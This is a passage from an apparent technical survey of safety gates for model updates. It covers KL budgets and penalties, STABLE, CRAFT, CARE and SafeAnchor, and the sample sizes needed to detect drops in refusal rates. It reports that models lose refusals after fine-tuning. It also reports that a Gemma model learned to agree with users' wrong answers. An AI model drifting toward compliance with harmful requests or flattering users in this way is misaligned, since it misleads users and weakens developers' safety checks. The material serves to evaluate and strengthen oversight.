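This is encouraging for a KL gate, but it compares only the two extremes and doesn't show whether KL could rank the updates in between, where a gate has to set its threshold. The first tokens of a reply to a harmful request mostly reflect whether the model refuses, so KL at those positions measures nearly the same thing as a refusal test. It also picks up changes that don't matter, such as a model starting its refusals with "Sorry" instead of "I cannot".

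*SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar plot. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of telecommunications questions and measured KL against the base version of Llama, which has had no refusal training. The test prompts were harmful requests about phone networks, such as how to get around authentication. KL was high in the first few tokens and soon fell. Because the reference is the base model, the plot shows which token positions the remaining safety training affects. It is easy to misread as showing where fine-tuning changed the model.

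With that reference, a higher KL is better. The model fine-tuned on the smallest dataset stayed furthest from the base version, and its harmful-output rate on a general set of harmful requests was 17.5%, up from 11.3% before fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned on the largest dataset came closest to the base version, and its rate was 27.0%. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but the example shows that the choice of reference model matters a great deal, because a gate that kept this model close to its base version would favor versions that refuse less often.

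### What an average over tokens hides

A short calculation shows how easily harmless rewording can outweigh a loss of refusals in such an average. Suppose an update raises the chance that a model's first token leads to compliance from 1% to 20%, and the two models agree on everything after that token. The KL per response, with the new model first, is

$$0.20\log_2\frac{0.20}{0.01} + 0.80\log_2\frac{0.80}{0.99} = 0.864 - 0.246 \approx 0.62\text{ bits}$$

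Over a 200-token response, this is again only 0.003 bits per token. Harmless wording changes of 0.02 bits per token in the same update would add 4 bits to the response, more than six times as much as the loss of refusals. A second update with slightly more rewording and no change in refusals would have the same average.

Averaging over only the first five tokens gives 0.12 bits per token, forty times as much. A gate that measured these tokens separately would therefore be much more sensitive to this kind of change, though not to a model that starts with a refusal and then answers.

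### How much harm a KL budget allows

KL can also give a guarantee. Take a fixed set of prompts and a fixed guard model, and sort all possible answers into harmful ones and the rest. If the harmful-output rate is $h$ before the update and $h'$ after it, the KL for a prompt splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = \Big[h'\log\frac{h'}{h} + (1-h')\log\frac{1-h'}{1-h}\Big] + h'\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{harmful}} + (1-h')\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rest}}$$

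The last two terms measure how the wording changed within each group, and neither can be negative. The KL per response is therefore at least as large as the part in square brackets, which depends only on the two rates. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the rule that replacing outputs with coarser labels cannot increase the KL between two distributions. The bound also holds for averages over a set of prompts.

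For a model that starts with a harmful-output rate of 1%, the smallest possible values are:

| Rate after the update | Minimum KL per response | Averaged over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0056 bits | 0.00003 bits |
| 5% | 0.060 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| 20% | 0.62 bits | 0.003 bits |
| 50% | 2.33 bits | 0.012 bits |
| 100% | 6.64 bits | 0.033 bits |

In their theory of reinforcement learning, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that making an outcome of probability $p$ certain requires a KL divergence of at least $-\log_2 p$ bits. The last row follows from this result.

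To guarantee through KL alone that the rate stays below 2%, a developer needs a budget of no more than about 0.006 bits per response. With the old model first in the formula, the limit is 0.0045 bits. Hardly any useful update would pass. The lowest KL among Chen and colleagues' 18 results was 0.4, at least 70 times the limit. They measured it on prompts from the new task, and a careful update might change the answers to harmful requests less, but the gap is large.

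Looser KL budgets do not guarantee any limit on how often a model gives harmful answers. If the 0.7-bit budget in Hoy and Celik's STABLE applies per token, it allows 140 bits over a 200-token response, about 21 times the divergence needed to go from 1% harmful answers to 100%. Even over a ten-token response, it would allow any rate of harmful answers. A model that uses up such a budget has not necessarily become harmful, and random updates of equal size have done no detected harm.

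KL also doesn't distinguish improvements from harmful changes. Supervised replay cut Mistral's harmful-output rate from 52.1% to 1.0%, a change that requires at least 0.98 bits, so a gate with a limit of 0.8 bits would reject it. The same gate could accept a rise from 1% to 20%. The problem is smaller for a model that is already safe. For the Llama model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a fall from 5.9% to 0.3% requires only 0.07 bits, while a rise to 39.7% requires at least 0.71. When harmful answers are already rare, more frequent refusals can't explain a large KL on harmful requests, so it indicates either more compliance or different wording.

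If the gate compares each update with the latest accepted version, ten updates that each use the full budget of 0.0056 bits can raise the rate from 1% to about 26%. The tenth version is then at least 0.9 bits from the original, about 160 times the budget for one step.

The guarantee covers only the prompts on which the developer measures KL. If a gate measures KL on the new task, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the inequality puts no limit on harmful answers to other requests. A mixed set of prompts helps only a little. If 1% of the prompts are harmful and the average KL stays within 0.0056 bits, the KL on the harmful prompts can be 0.56 bits, which is enough to raise the rate of harmful answers to them from 1% to almost 19%. Even a gate that uses only harmful requests gives no guarantee about the same requests in another language or phrasing.

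### KL as a training penalty

A gate measures KL once training is over. A penalty makes KL part of what training minimises, so that the model looks for a solution near the original:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

A larger $\lambda$ holds the model closer. Many developers use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, where they subtract it from the reward $r$:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

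The best model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the $\beta = 0.05$ that Chen and colleagues used, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The penalty therefore hardly limits how much the model can learn, but it favours keeping the original proportions among the correct answers.

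The KL penalty made little difference to forgetting. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models by reinforcement learning without the penalty, and the models still stayed close to the original. Most of the protection against forgetting comes from training on the model's own answers.

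Supervised fine-tuning has no such built-in restraint, so a penalty matters more there. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues applied one to a small set of examples of good behaviour, much as logit matching does with replay examples. In their main test, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on deliberately harmful medical advice, which also makes models behave badly on unrelated questions. They wanted the model to learn the medical behaviour without behaving badly elsewhere, and had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers available.

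A KL penalty on those examples and a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers gave the two best trade-offs among the methods compared. Simply mixing the examples into the training data made the model's general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved that behaviour, but the model then learned less of the task. SafeLoRA did worse than the other methods, and no method eliminated the trade-off.

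The comparison with mixing may make the penalty look better than it is. One of the researchers explained in the comments below the post that the example answers did not come from the model itself, and that some were good only compared with a worse alternative. Mixing teaches the model to copy these answers, including their flaws, while the penalty uses them only to compare the new model with the original, which was well behaved. When the team mixed in a more varied safety dataset instead, the results improved. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment on Mistral, mixing did better than the penalty because the stored refusals were good and the original model was not.

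In the second test, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the right answer, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. The KL penalty looked promising, though another method did better and the results varied widely over six seeds. The protection was mostly limited to topics close to those in the corrective examples, a weakness that also affects gates. Corrections of wrong claims about capital cities, for instance, did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers to the arithmetic problems it had trained on.

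A developer may have no safety examples, so *Mask the Target* (Xu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applies a penalty to the new training data. But an ordinary KL penalty on that data works against the training. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token $y$ a probability of 5%, and training raises it to 60% while all the other tokens keep their relative proportions. The model has learned what it should, but the KL from the original is 1.0 bit.

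Their solution uses the same kind of split as the guarantee above, with "token $y$" and "any other token" as the two groups:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}) = \Big[\text{change in the probability of } y\Big] + \big(1-p_{\text{old}}(y)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}^{\setminus y}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}^{\setminus y}\big)$$

Here $p^{\setminus y}$ is the model's distribution with $y$ removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. They penalise only this second KL, which is zero in the example.

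They compared this masked penalty with an ordinary KL penalty and the STABLE gate on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning maths. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The original model's perplexity on the maths was 3.21.

| Training | Perplexity on new maths | Rise on Wikipedia text | Rise on story passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.05 | 37% | 42% |
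| STABLE's KL gate | 2.90 | 12% | 14% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 2.86 | 10% | 12% |
| Masked KL penalty | 2.87 | 4% | 2% |

The gate prevented 68% and 67% of the rise on the two kinds of text, and the ordinary penalty prevented 73% and 71%. Using KL as a gate rather than a penalty therefore made little difference for general English, and both versions learned the maths better than unrestrained training did. The advantage of masking is less certain, because it is 16 and 24 percentage points in this comparison but Xu and colleagues report only 1 to 4 points elsewhere.

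They also measured refusals after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical papers. The original model refused 98.0% of 100 requests from XSTest. Four types of adapter lowered the refusal rate by 11.0 to 16.0 points without a penalty and by 0.2 to 0.8 points with the masked penalty. The penalty also somewhat reduced how much the model learned about medicine. A standard adapter lowered perplexity on the medical papers from 7.30 to 6.68 with the penalty and to 6.50 without it.

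This result would be striking, since the penalty used no harmful requests, but it is hard to interpret. XSTest contains both harmless and harmful requests. The paper describes the figure as a refusal rate on safe prompts, yet treats a fall in it as damage. The starting rate of 98% suggests that the requests were harmful, because few usable models refuse nearly every harmless one. The test also left out the ordinary penalty and the gate, so it can't show whether masking was needed to protect refusals.

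Like logit matching, a KL penalty preserves the original model's faults along with its strengths. Xu and colleagues advise against using their penalty unchanged when fine-tuning is meant to make a model safer. They fine-tuned each model only once, so their results don't show whether small changes would add up over several rounds.

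## STABLE, a gate on adapter merges

STABLE, which Hoy and Celik published in October 2025, sets how much of a finished adapter to merge. They built it to stop a model from forgetting facts as it learns new ones, but the procedure would also work with other metrics, including refusal rate.

The adapters come from SEAL, a method introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025). SEAL prompts a model to list a passage's implications, then trains an adapter on that list. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that best help the updated model answer questions about the passage without having it in context.

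After learning a single passage this way, Qwen2.5-7B answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, up from 32.7%. But when Zweiger and colleagues applied such edits in sequence without a gate, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

### Three measures of forgetting

STABLE checks each new merge using "anchor" questions drawn from every passage the model has already learned. The gate compares the model's answers with and without the new adapter, using one of three metrics that the developer picks in advance.

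The first is the drop in accuracy:

$$f_{\text{acc}} = \max(0,\; A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}})$$

$A$ is the share of anchor questions answered correctly. Hoy and Celik call this exact match, although a language model does the marking.

The second is the rise in bits per token, a measure of lost confidence:

$$b(\theta) = -\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t),\qquad f_{\text{bits}} = \max(0,\; b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}})$$

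Here $p_\theta(x_t)$ is the probability that model $\theta$ gave to token $t$ of its own answer. A rise of 0.08 bits means the typical token is about 95% as probable as before. Because each version scores its own answers, a model that becomes more confident in wrong answers gets a perfect score of zero. The metric would be a poor test of safety, since a model that went from hesitant refusals to fluent compliance would pass.

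The third is KL divergence, estimated on text that the updated model writes:

$$f_{\text{KL}} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{before}}(x_t)}$$

This is the simple, noisy estimate that Amini and colleagues set out to improve. Its budget is set per token and is far too loose to guarantee any limit on harmful answers.

### One pass through the algorithm

If the metric is within the budget $\varepsilon$, the gate merges the whole adapter. If not, it looks for the largest scale $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 that satisfies

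$$f(\alpha\,\Delta W) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change to the weights. It searches by bisection, testing the middle of the remaining range each time and discarding half. Hoy and Celik allowed five tests per adapter. If no scale passes, the gate rejects the adapter and leaves the model as it was.

Suppose the budget is 0.7 bits per token and the full adapter has a KL of 1.4. The adapter is over budget, so the search begins.

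| Test | Scale | KL | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.42 | Within budget, try larger |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.84 | Over budget, try smaller |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.61 | Within budget, try larger |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Over budget, try smaller |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.67 | Within budget, merge at this scale |

The gate merges 69% of the adapter. An accuracy gate might have merged all of it. If the model answered 12 of 20 anchor questions correctly before the merge and 11 after it, accuracy would drop by 5 points, which is within a 7% budget.

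Bisection works only if a smaller scale lowers the metric. This is reasonable to assume for KL but less so for accuracy, as Aharon and colleagues' results with shrunken adapters showed. The gate also doesn't check whether the model still learns the new fact after the adapter is scaled down, so it can accept a merge from which the model learns nothing.

### Eight passages in a row

Hoy and Celik tested the three gates on Qwen2.5-7B. In each of 12 runs, the model learned eight randomly chosen passages one after another, with a rank-32 adapter for each. The first merge had no gate because there were no anchor questions yet, which left seven gate decisions per run and 84 per setting.

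STABLE tests two budgets for each gate. The main text reports only the better one, and the appendix reports both. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight passages for the original and final models, and the final model's KL from the original in bits per token.

| Gate and budget | Accuracy | Summed gain | KL from original | Merged whole / shrunk / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 7% | 33.5% → 38.5% | +0.397 | 1.39 | 43 / 41 / 0 |
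| Accuracy, 10% | 33.7% → 37.8% | +0.330 | 1.46 | 51 / 33 / 0 |
| Bits, 0.08 | 32.2% → 34.9% | +0.216 | 1.35 | 34 / 50 / 0 |
| Bits, 0.06 | 33.3% → 35.1% | +0.147 | 1.84 | 23 / 59 / 2 |
| KL, 0.7 | 32.6% → 34.5% | +0.154 | 1.56 | 60 / 15 / 9 |
| KL, 0.5 | 32.0% → 29.5% | −0.201 | 1.46 | 42 / 25 / 17 |

The paper describes the best result, +0.397, as a cumulative improvement of 40%. That figure is the sum of the gains on eight passages, so the average gain is about 5 percentage points per passage.

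The accuracy gate came out ahead with either budget, but the evidence for its lead is weak. If the eight passages count as independent, the reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.2 in each final total, and the accuracy gate's lead over the KL gate is 0.24. The original model's total varied by 0.14 between settings, even though its starting scores suggest that the settings mostly used the same passages. The accuracy gate also had an advantage because it selected merges by accuracy on the passages used in the final test.

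For these factual questions, total KL was a poor guide to how much the model had kept. At their better budgets, the three gates left the model at similar KL distances from the original, with the KL gate's model the furthest away. Tightening the KL budget from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced total KL by only about 7% but turned a small gain into a loss.

The KL gate's rejections are also odd. With a budget of 0.7 bits per token, the gate kept about 92% of each adapter it shrank, on average, so those adapters were only slightly too large. Yet it rejected nine others that supposedly failed at every scale it tried. For small updates, KL grows with the square of the scale, so shrinking an adapter to a tenth of its size, the smallest scale tried, should cut its KL to about a hundredth. An adapter that still failed would need a full-size KL of more than about 70 bits per token. Noise in the KL estimate seems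 a likelier explanation.

The appendix describes one source of such noise: sometimes the updated model generated a token to which the reference model had given almost no probability, and this one token dominated the average. Hoy and Celik removed these extreme values from the per-step KL statistics. That is sensible for a summary of factual edits, but a safety gate would need to account for them, because when a model that used to refuse starts to comply, the first token of its response can produce one of these extreme values.

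### Which version is the reference?

The formulas compare the updated model with a "base" model, which could mean the original or the latest merge. It probably means the latest merge. The appendix describes the per-step KL as drift "between consecutive models", and the average per-step KL never exceeded 0.46 bits under the looser KL budget. The final model was 1.56 bits from the original, more than twice that budget. A gate that compared every candidate with the original would normally have stopped the drift well before that point.

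The purpose of the accuracy gate also favours this reading. The original model could answer only about a third of the questions. Suppose that learning a passage raises accuracy on it from 30% to 60%, and a later merge cuts it to 35%. That is still above the original 30%, so a gate that measured forgetting against the original model would allow merges to erase most new knowledge.

A safety-trained model has its refusals from the start, so the original model is the more natural reference for them. A gate could therefore compare facts against the latest merge and refusals against the original.

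### No ungated run and no harmful requests

Hoy and Celik did not run the same sequence without a gate, so their results can't show how much forgetting any of the gates prevented. The nearest comparison is the sequence of ungated edits in Zweiger and colleagues' experiments, which supports only the general point that forgetting occurs. Xu and colleagues included ungated training in their comparison, but only for a single fine-tune of a much smaller model.

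STABLE's safety value is untested. Hoy and Celik used no harmful prompts and did not measure refusal or over-refusal rates. All the anchor questions were factual, so the model could have stopped refusing harmful requests entirely without affecting the accuracy gate. It may also have refused few requests to begin with, since Hoy and Celik built on SEAL's code, and SEAL uses the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B.

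Using STABLE for safety would mean adding harmful requests to the anchor set and measuring the rate of refusals or harmful outputs instead of accuracy. The search would stay the same but need more care, because refusals can return abruptly as an adapter shrinks, and a few requests may not show where that happens.

### Estimating the risk of a regression

STABLE treats its measurement as exact. A design from June 2026 takes uncertainty into account. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, describes a gate called CARE that decides whether to use a training recipe again, based on what it did in earlier rounds. For each protected ability $j$, CARE estimates the recipe's average effect $\mu_j$ and the uncertainty $\sigma_j$. The probability of losing more than a tolerated amount $\varepsilon$ is then

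$$P(\text{loss}_j > \varepsilon) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\varepsilon-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. CARE rejects the recipe if this probability is above a set limit for any protected ability. Otherwise it can reuse the recipe, adapt it, or try it on a small scale first.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a recipe lowers the refusal rate by 1 point on average and the developer tolerates a loss of up to 3 points. The probability of a loss of more than 3 points is 2% if the uncertainty is 1 point, and 16% if the uncertainty is 2 points. A gate with a 5% limit would accept the recipe in the first case and reject it in the second, although the expected loss is the same.

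Lin tested a much simpler gate. It tracked one score, the pass rate on programming problems, and compared the score at the end of each training round with its peak during that round. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters went through ten rounds of reinforcement learning. The smaller model finished at 9.5% with the gate and 4.9% without it. The larger model finished at 13.8% with the gate and 11.8% without it, a difference well within the noise.

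The gate avoided some losses but did not make the training worthwhile. In a separate comparison over five rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% before any training, 20.0% after training with the gate, and 12.3% after training without it.

The gate checked each result too late, after the round had ended. In the ungated runs on the larger model, about 78% of the fall from the peak occurred in a single weight update, typically near the 17th of 20. Another rule carried the peak version forward and ended the next round three updates past the point where the previous round had peaked. It reached 22.2%. The drop may look sharper than it was, partly because each reading came from 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem. Still, a developer who saves several versions of an adapter during training can try an earlier one when the last fails a gate, instead of only being able to shrink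 the last.

Lin also tried KL penalties on the larger model, over three rounds of 50 updates. The pass rate ended at 22% without a penalty, 8% with a fixed penalty and 0% with one that increased each round. Lin attributes the lower rates to the penalty holding the model close to the damaged version left by the previous round. A gate that uses the latest merge as its reference could have the same problem.

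### Letting KL set the size of a merge

Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, replace the accept-or-shrink decision with a formula. CRAFT leaves the model's weights alone and learns small edits to its activations. Similar tasks share one edit. A new task trains a copy of the shared edit $\phi$, with a KL penalty that holds it near the current state, and CRAFT then blends the two:

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = w\,\phi_{\text{trained}} + (1-w)\,\phi_{\text{shared}},\qquad w = \frac{h}{h+k}$$

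Here $k$ is the KL between the trained and shared versions, and $h$ is the KL at which CRAFT keeps half of the change. With $h = 0.6$, a task that ended with a KL of 1.83 got a weight of 0.25.

CRAFT shrinks large updates more than STABLE does, and it keeps less of an update the higher the update's KL. If KL grows with the square of the scale, which is only a rough approximation for large updates, blending with weight $w$ reduces a KL of $k$ to about $w^2k$. CRAFT would then reduce a KL of 1.4 to 0.13 and a KL of 5.4 to 0.05. STABLE with a budget of 0.7 would shrink both updates only until they fit, leaving a KL of almost 0.7 each time.

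The blending greatly reduced forgetting in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which learned eight tasks in turn. Tasks whose shared edit later changed lost an average of 21.6 points without the KL penalty, 13.7 points with the penalty when the new edit replaced the old one, and 1.9 points with both the penalty and the blending. Larger values of $h$, which keep more of each update, led to more forgetting.

Hossen and colleagues also report that forgetting increased with the merge weight, not with the KL. Across 11 tasks, forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the weight and −0.65 with the KL. The two correlations are the same result, because the weight is calculated from the KL and always falls as the KL rises. The negative sign does show that a large KL measured before the merge may go with little forgetting once the gate has shrunk the update.

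CRAFT measures KL on the new task, whereas STABLE uses questions about what the model learned earlier. Hossen and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting depends on KL on prompts from earlier tasks, and that their penalty does not provably limit it. STABLE's choice of prompts is therefore better in this respect. Neither Hossen and colleagues nor Lin measured refusals.

### Losses hidden by an average

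STABLE's accuracy metric subtracts one average from another, so if a merge makes the model forget five answers but get five others right, the measured drop is zero. *SAGE* (2026), which gates changes to an AI agent's skills rather than its weights, avoids this by comparing results question by question. It gives losses extra weight and accepts a change only if the gains exceed them by a statistically reliable margin. On one maths test, this cut the regression rate from 36.5% to zero and raised the final score from 34.2 to 48.8.

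Counting losses separately matters even more for a safety gate. If a model starts refusing a request for an insult and starts answering a request for a bomb recipe, its refusal rate stays the same, but the new refusal does not make up for the new answer.

In a study by Hu and Tang, cited in *TAME*'s (2026) review of such gates, statistical tests did no better on final scores than accepting every apparent improvement. The gates' guarantees also differ in scope. *BRIDGE* (2026) limits errors across a population of tasks, not for one deployed model. *SAGE* controls the error in each decision, so the risk can still build up over many updates. An earlier gate, SGM, spreads a single error allowance over the whole run, which limits the chance of ever accepting a change that lowers the average score.

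## Refusal-rate thresholds and how small a drop they can detect

A gate can count how many test requests a model refuses. SafeAnchor, which Guo and colleagues published in April 2026, does this after every fine-tune and repairs the model if refusals have dropped too far. But a few hundred test requests give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate, so a gate can miss a real drop or react when there was none.

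### How SafeAnchor works

SafeAnchor operates mainly during training. It uses 500 examples, a mix of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, to compute the Fisher information, the sensitivity measure that Springer and colleagues also used. It then finds the directions in which a small change to an adapter would most affect the answers. In a typical adapter, about eight of 131,072 directions account for 90% of the sensitivity.

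Training then removes most of the new task's gradient $g$ along those directions:

$$\hat g = (I - VV^\top)\,g + a\,VV^\top g$$

The columns of $V$ are the protected directions. The factor $a$ is 0 in the most sensitive layers, which blocks all movement along those directions, and is closer to 1 in less sensitive layers.

Guo and colleagues also use a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, which they call an anchor, to discourage changes in the model's answers to the 500 examples. The penalty is KL(previous‖new), where "previous" is the model before the current task.

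After each task, SafeAnchor tests the model on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a guard model counts the refusals. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below the original model's, SafeAnchor trains the model for another 200 steps on a mix of safety examples and the new task's data, then tests it again. It can repeat this repair once, then moves on to the next task whatever the result, so the check never rejects an update.

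### Five tasks in a row

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn. The table shows the average safety score over five seeds.

| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

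SafeAnchor slowed the decline to about two points per task, and the model learned the new subjects about as well as without it. Mixing in safety examples worked surprisingly poorly, given that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado almost eliminated harmful outputs with a similar share of replay. They used only requests that the original model already handled correctly, which may partly explain the difference.

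The refusal check contributed little to the improvement. When Guo and colleagues added the parts one by one in the three-task version, the projection raised the final score from 43.6 to 82.4, the KL anchor raised it to 83.7, and the check raised it to 85.2. The check therefore accounts for 1.5 of the 41.6 points gained, and even that is uncertain. With a tolerance of 15% instead of 5%, the final score was 82.7, one point lower than with no check. A check that seldom fires should not make a model less safe, so that difference is probably noise.

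Recomputing the protected directions after each task mattered more. Keeping the original directions throughout lowered the final score by 5.1 points. This fits Springer and colleagues' argument that a one-off projection can't protect a model for long.

The check fired in only 3 of 15 tests, once after law and twice after code. The repairs raised the average measured refusal rate from 86.2% to 88.9%, or about five more refusals among the 200 requests.

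The check probably measured refusals, though this isn't entirely clear. The method defines it on refusals, but the appendix calculates the trigger line as 95% of 91.4, which is the starting safety score, an average of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias. A check on that score should have fired much more often, because the score after the code task was 85.2, below the line of 86.8. If the check did use refusals, the calculation is right only if the original model's refusal rate was also 91.4%.

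The safety score can therefore fall a long way without triggering the check. Suppose the refusal rate drops from 95% to 92% while truthfulness and lack of bias each drop by 12 points. The safety score falls by 9 points, but the drop in refusals is still within the tolerance. Over-refusal doesn't affect the check either, and Guo and colleagues report no figure for it.

### What 200 requests can detect

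Suppose the original model refuses 190 of the 200 requests, or 95%. A rate 5% lower is 90.25%, so a repair starts if the updated model refuses 180 or fewer. If each request is an independent trial and the original model's true refusal rate is exactly 95%, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a repair.

| True refusal rate after the update | Chance of a repair |
|---|---|
| 95% (no change) | 0.3% |
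| 92% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 85% | 99% |

False alarms are rare, but the check detects a drop in the refusal rate from 95% to 92% only about one time in five. That drop raises the share of harmful requests the model fails to refuse from 5% to 8%, an increase of more than half. Mistakes by the guard model would cause more false alarms and more missed drops.

Testing more requests would not help here, because a refusal rate of 92% is within the tolerance. With 1,000 requests, the chance of a repair falls to 2%. With a larger test set, the gate enforces its tolerance more reliably, so the tolerance itself has to be right. Even a 5% tolerance for lost refusals lets a model that starts at 99% fall to just above 94%, which raises the share of harmful requests it doesn't refuse almost sixfold. A developer who cares mainly about harmful answers should set the tolerance for those instead.

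An average over topics can also hide a large drop in one of them. If the 200 requests cover ten topics equally and the refusal rate on one topic falls from 95% to 50%, the overall rate falls only to 90.5%, which is still above the trigger line.

### Slow drift and the choice of reference

SafeAnchor compares refusals with the original model's, which is its best protection against slow drift. Consider a gate with the same 5% tolerance that compares each update with the previous version. If every update loses 4% of the remaining refusals and the measurements are exact, the gate accepts them all. After ten updates, the refusal rate is

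$$95\% \times 0.96^{10} \approx 63\%$$

A gate that compared each version with the original would accept the first update, at 91.2%, and stop the second, at 87.6%.

Medical regulators face the same problem when a device's software changes repeatedly. *BRIDGE* cites work on approval policies that uses the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline caused by approving too many slightly worse versions. SafeAnchor's KL anchor is also vulnerable to this decline because it compares each model with the previous version.

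No developer will keep the same reference forever. The original model may refuse requests that a new policy allows, or a major upgrade may replace it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate "bridge test" for such moments, which compares the new reference with the old one on the same metric and the same kind of test cases. For a refusal rate $R$, the total loss then has a known limit:

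$$R_{\text{now}} \ge R_{\text{original}} - \varepsilon - \sum_k \rho_k$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the loss that the gate allows against the current reference, and $\rho_k$ is the loss it allowed when the developer replaced the reference for the $k$th time. If the gate allows a loss of 3 points and each of four replacements allowed 1 point, the refusal rate can be at most 7 points below the original, provided that every test result was correct. This bound no longer holds if the developer switches to a different guard model.

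A gate can also compare an update with two reference models. The gate in *Safin-1.5* (2026) accepts an update only if it improves safety over the current model and keeps compliance with harmless requests close to the initial model's. This suits repeated safety training, where the slow drift may be towards over-refusal. It would be too strict for ordinary updates, since there is no reason to expect that teaching a model medicine will make it safer.

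### The drop that disappeared

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Gains* that a small refusal test can easily mislead. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own correct answers to maths problems and tested whether it still refused harmful requests. On a test of 10 requests, the refusal rate fell by 10 points, in line with other reports of safety drift, but this was a difference of one request. The drop disappeared when they used 50 requests.

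Even 50 requests were too few to measure a change in refusal rate reliably. The larger test was run three times on the same saved versions of a model trained on its own majority answers, so the model was identical in each run. The refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second result was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −19.6 to −3.4, and could have been published as a safety finding if it had been the only run. A gate with a 5% tolerance would have blocked the update or let it through depending on which run the developer did.

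Each request had four sampled answers, which gives 200 answers in total, but these don't carry as much information as answers to 200 different requests. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. The usual correction divides the number of answers by the design effect

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Xu and colleagues measured a design effect between 1.8 and 2.8, so their 200 answers were worth about 70 to 110 independent ones. The smallest change that the test could reliably detect was 9 to 12 points. They conclude only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points, which leaves room for a serious loss of refusals. More samples per request would help little, and the remedy is more requests.

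Similar prompts cause the same problem, and many test sets contain groups of prompts that come from one template or paraphrase each other. With groups of 25 and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a set of 520 prompts gives only as much precision as about 150 independent ones.

### How many requests a gate needs

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often standard test sets detect a difference between two models when harmful answers are rare. If one model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and the other to 0.5%, a test with 400 requests, the size of HarmBench, detects the difference 18.7% of the time. AdvBench's 520 requests raise this to 22.6%. Detecting it 80% of the time requires 3,679 requests for each model.

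That example concerns an improvement, whereas a gate looks for losses. The same formula covers both. To detect a change from rate $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model needs about

$$n \approx 6.18\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent requests.

| Change to detect | Requests per model |
|---|---|
| Refusals fall from 95% to 85% | 108 |
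| Refusals fall from 95% to 90% | 340 |
| Refusals fall from 95% to 92% | 832 |
| Harmful outputs rise from 1% to 2% | 1,824 |
| Harmful outputs fall from 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many requests. A gate with 200 requests can therefore detect large drops in the refusal rate, such as those that follow unprotected fine-tuning, but not the small drops that add up over many updates.

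Even if a model gives no harmful answers to $n$ independent requests, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 200 requests, that is 1.5%. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, gives a 95% interval of 96% to 100% for models that refused all 100 of its test requests. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, would have given an interval of zero width, because every resample of a perfect score is also perfect.

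Kaur points out that comparing two rates is harder than proving that one rate is low. Only 299 requests without a harmful answer are needed to rule out a harmful-output rate of 1% or more. A small test set can therefore show that a model is reasonably safe, but not whether an update made it worse.

### Comparing the same requests

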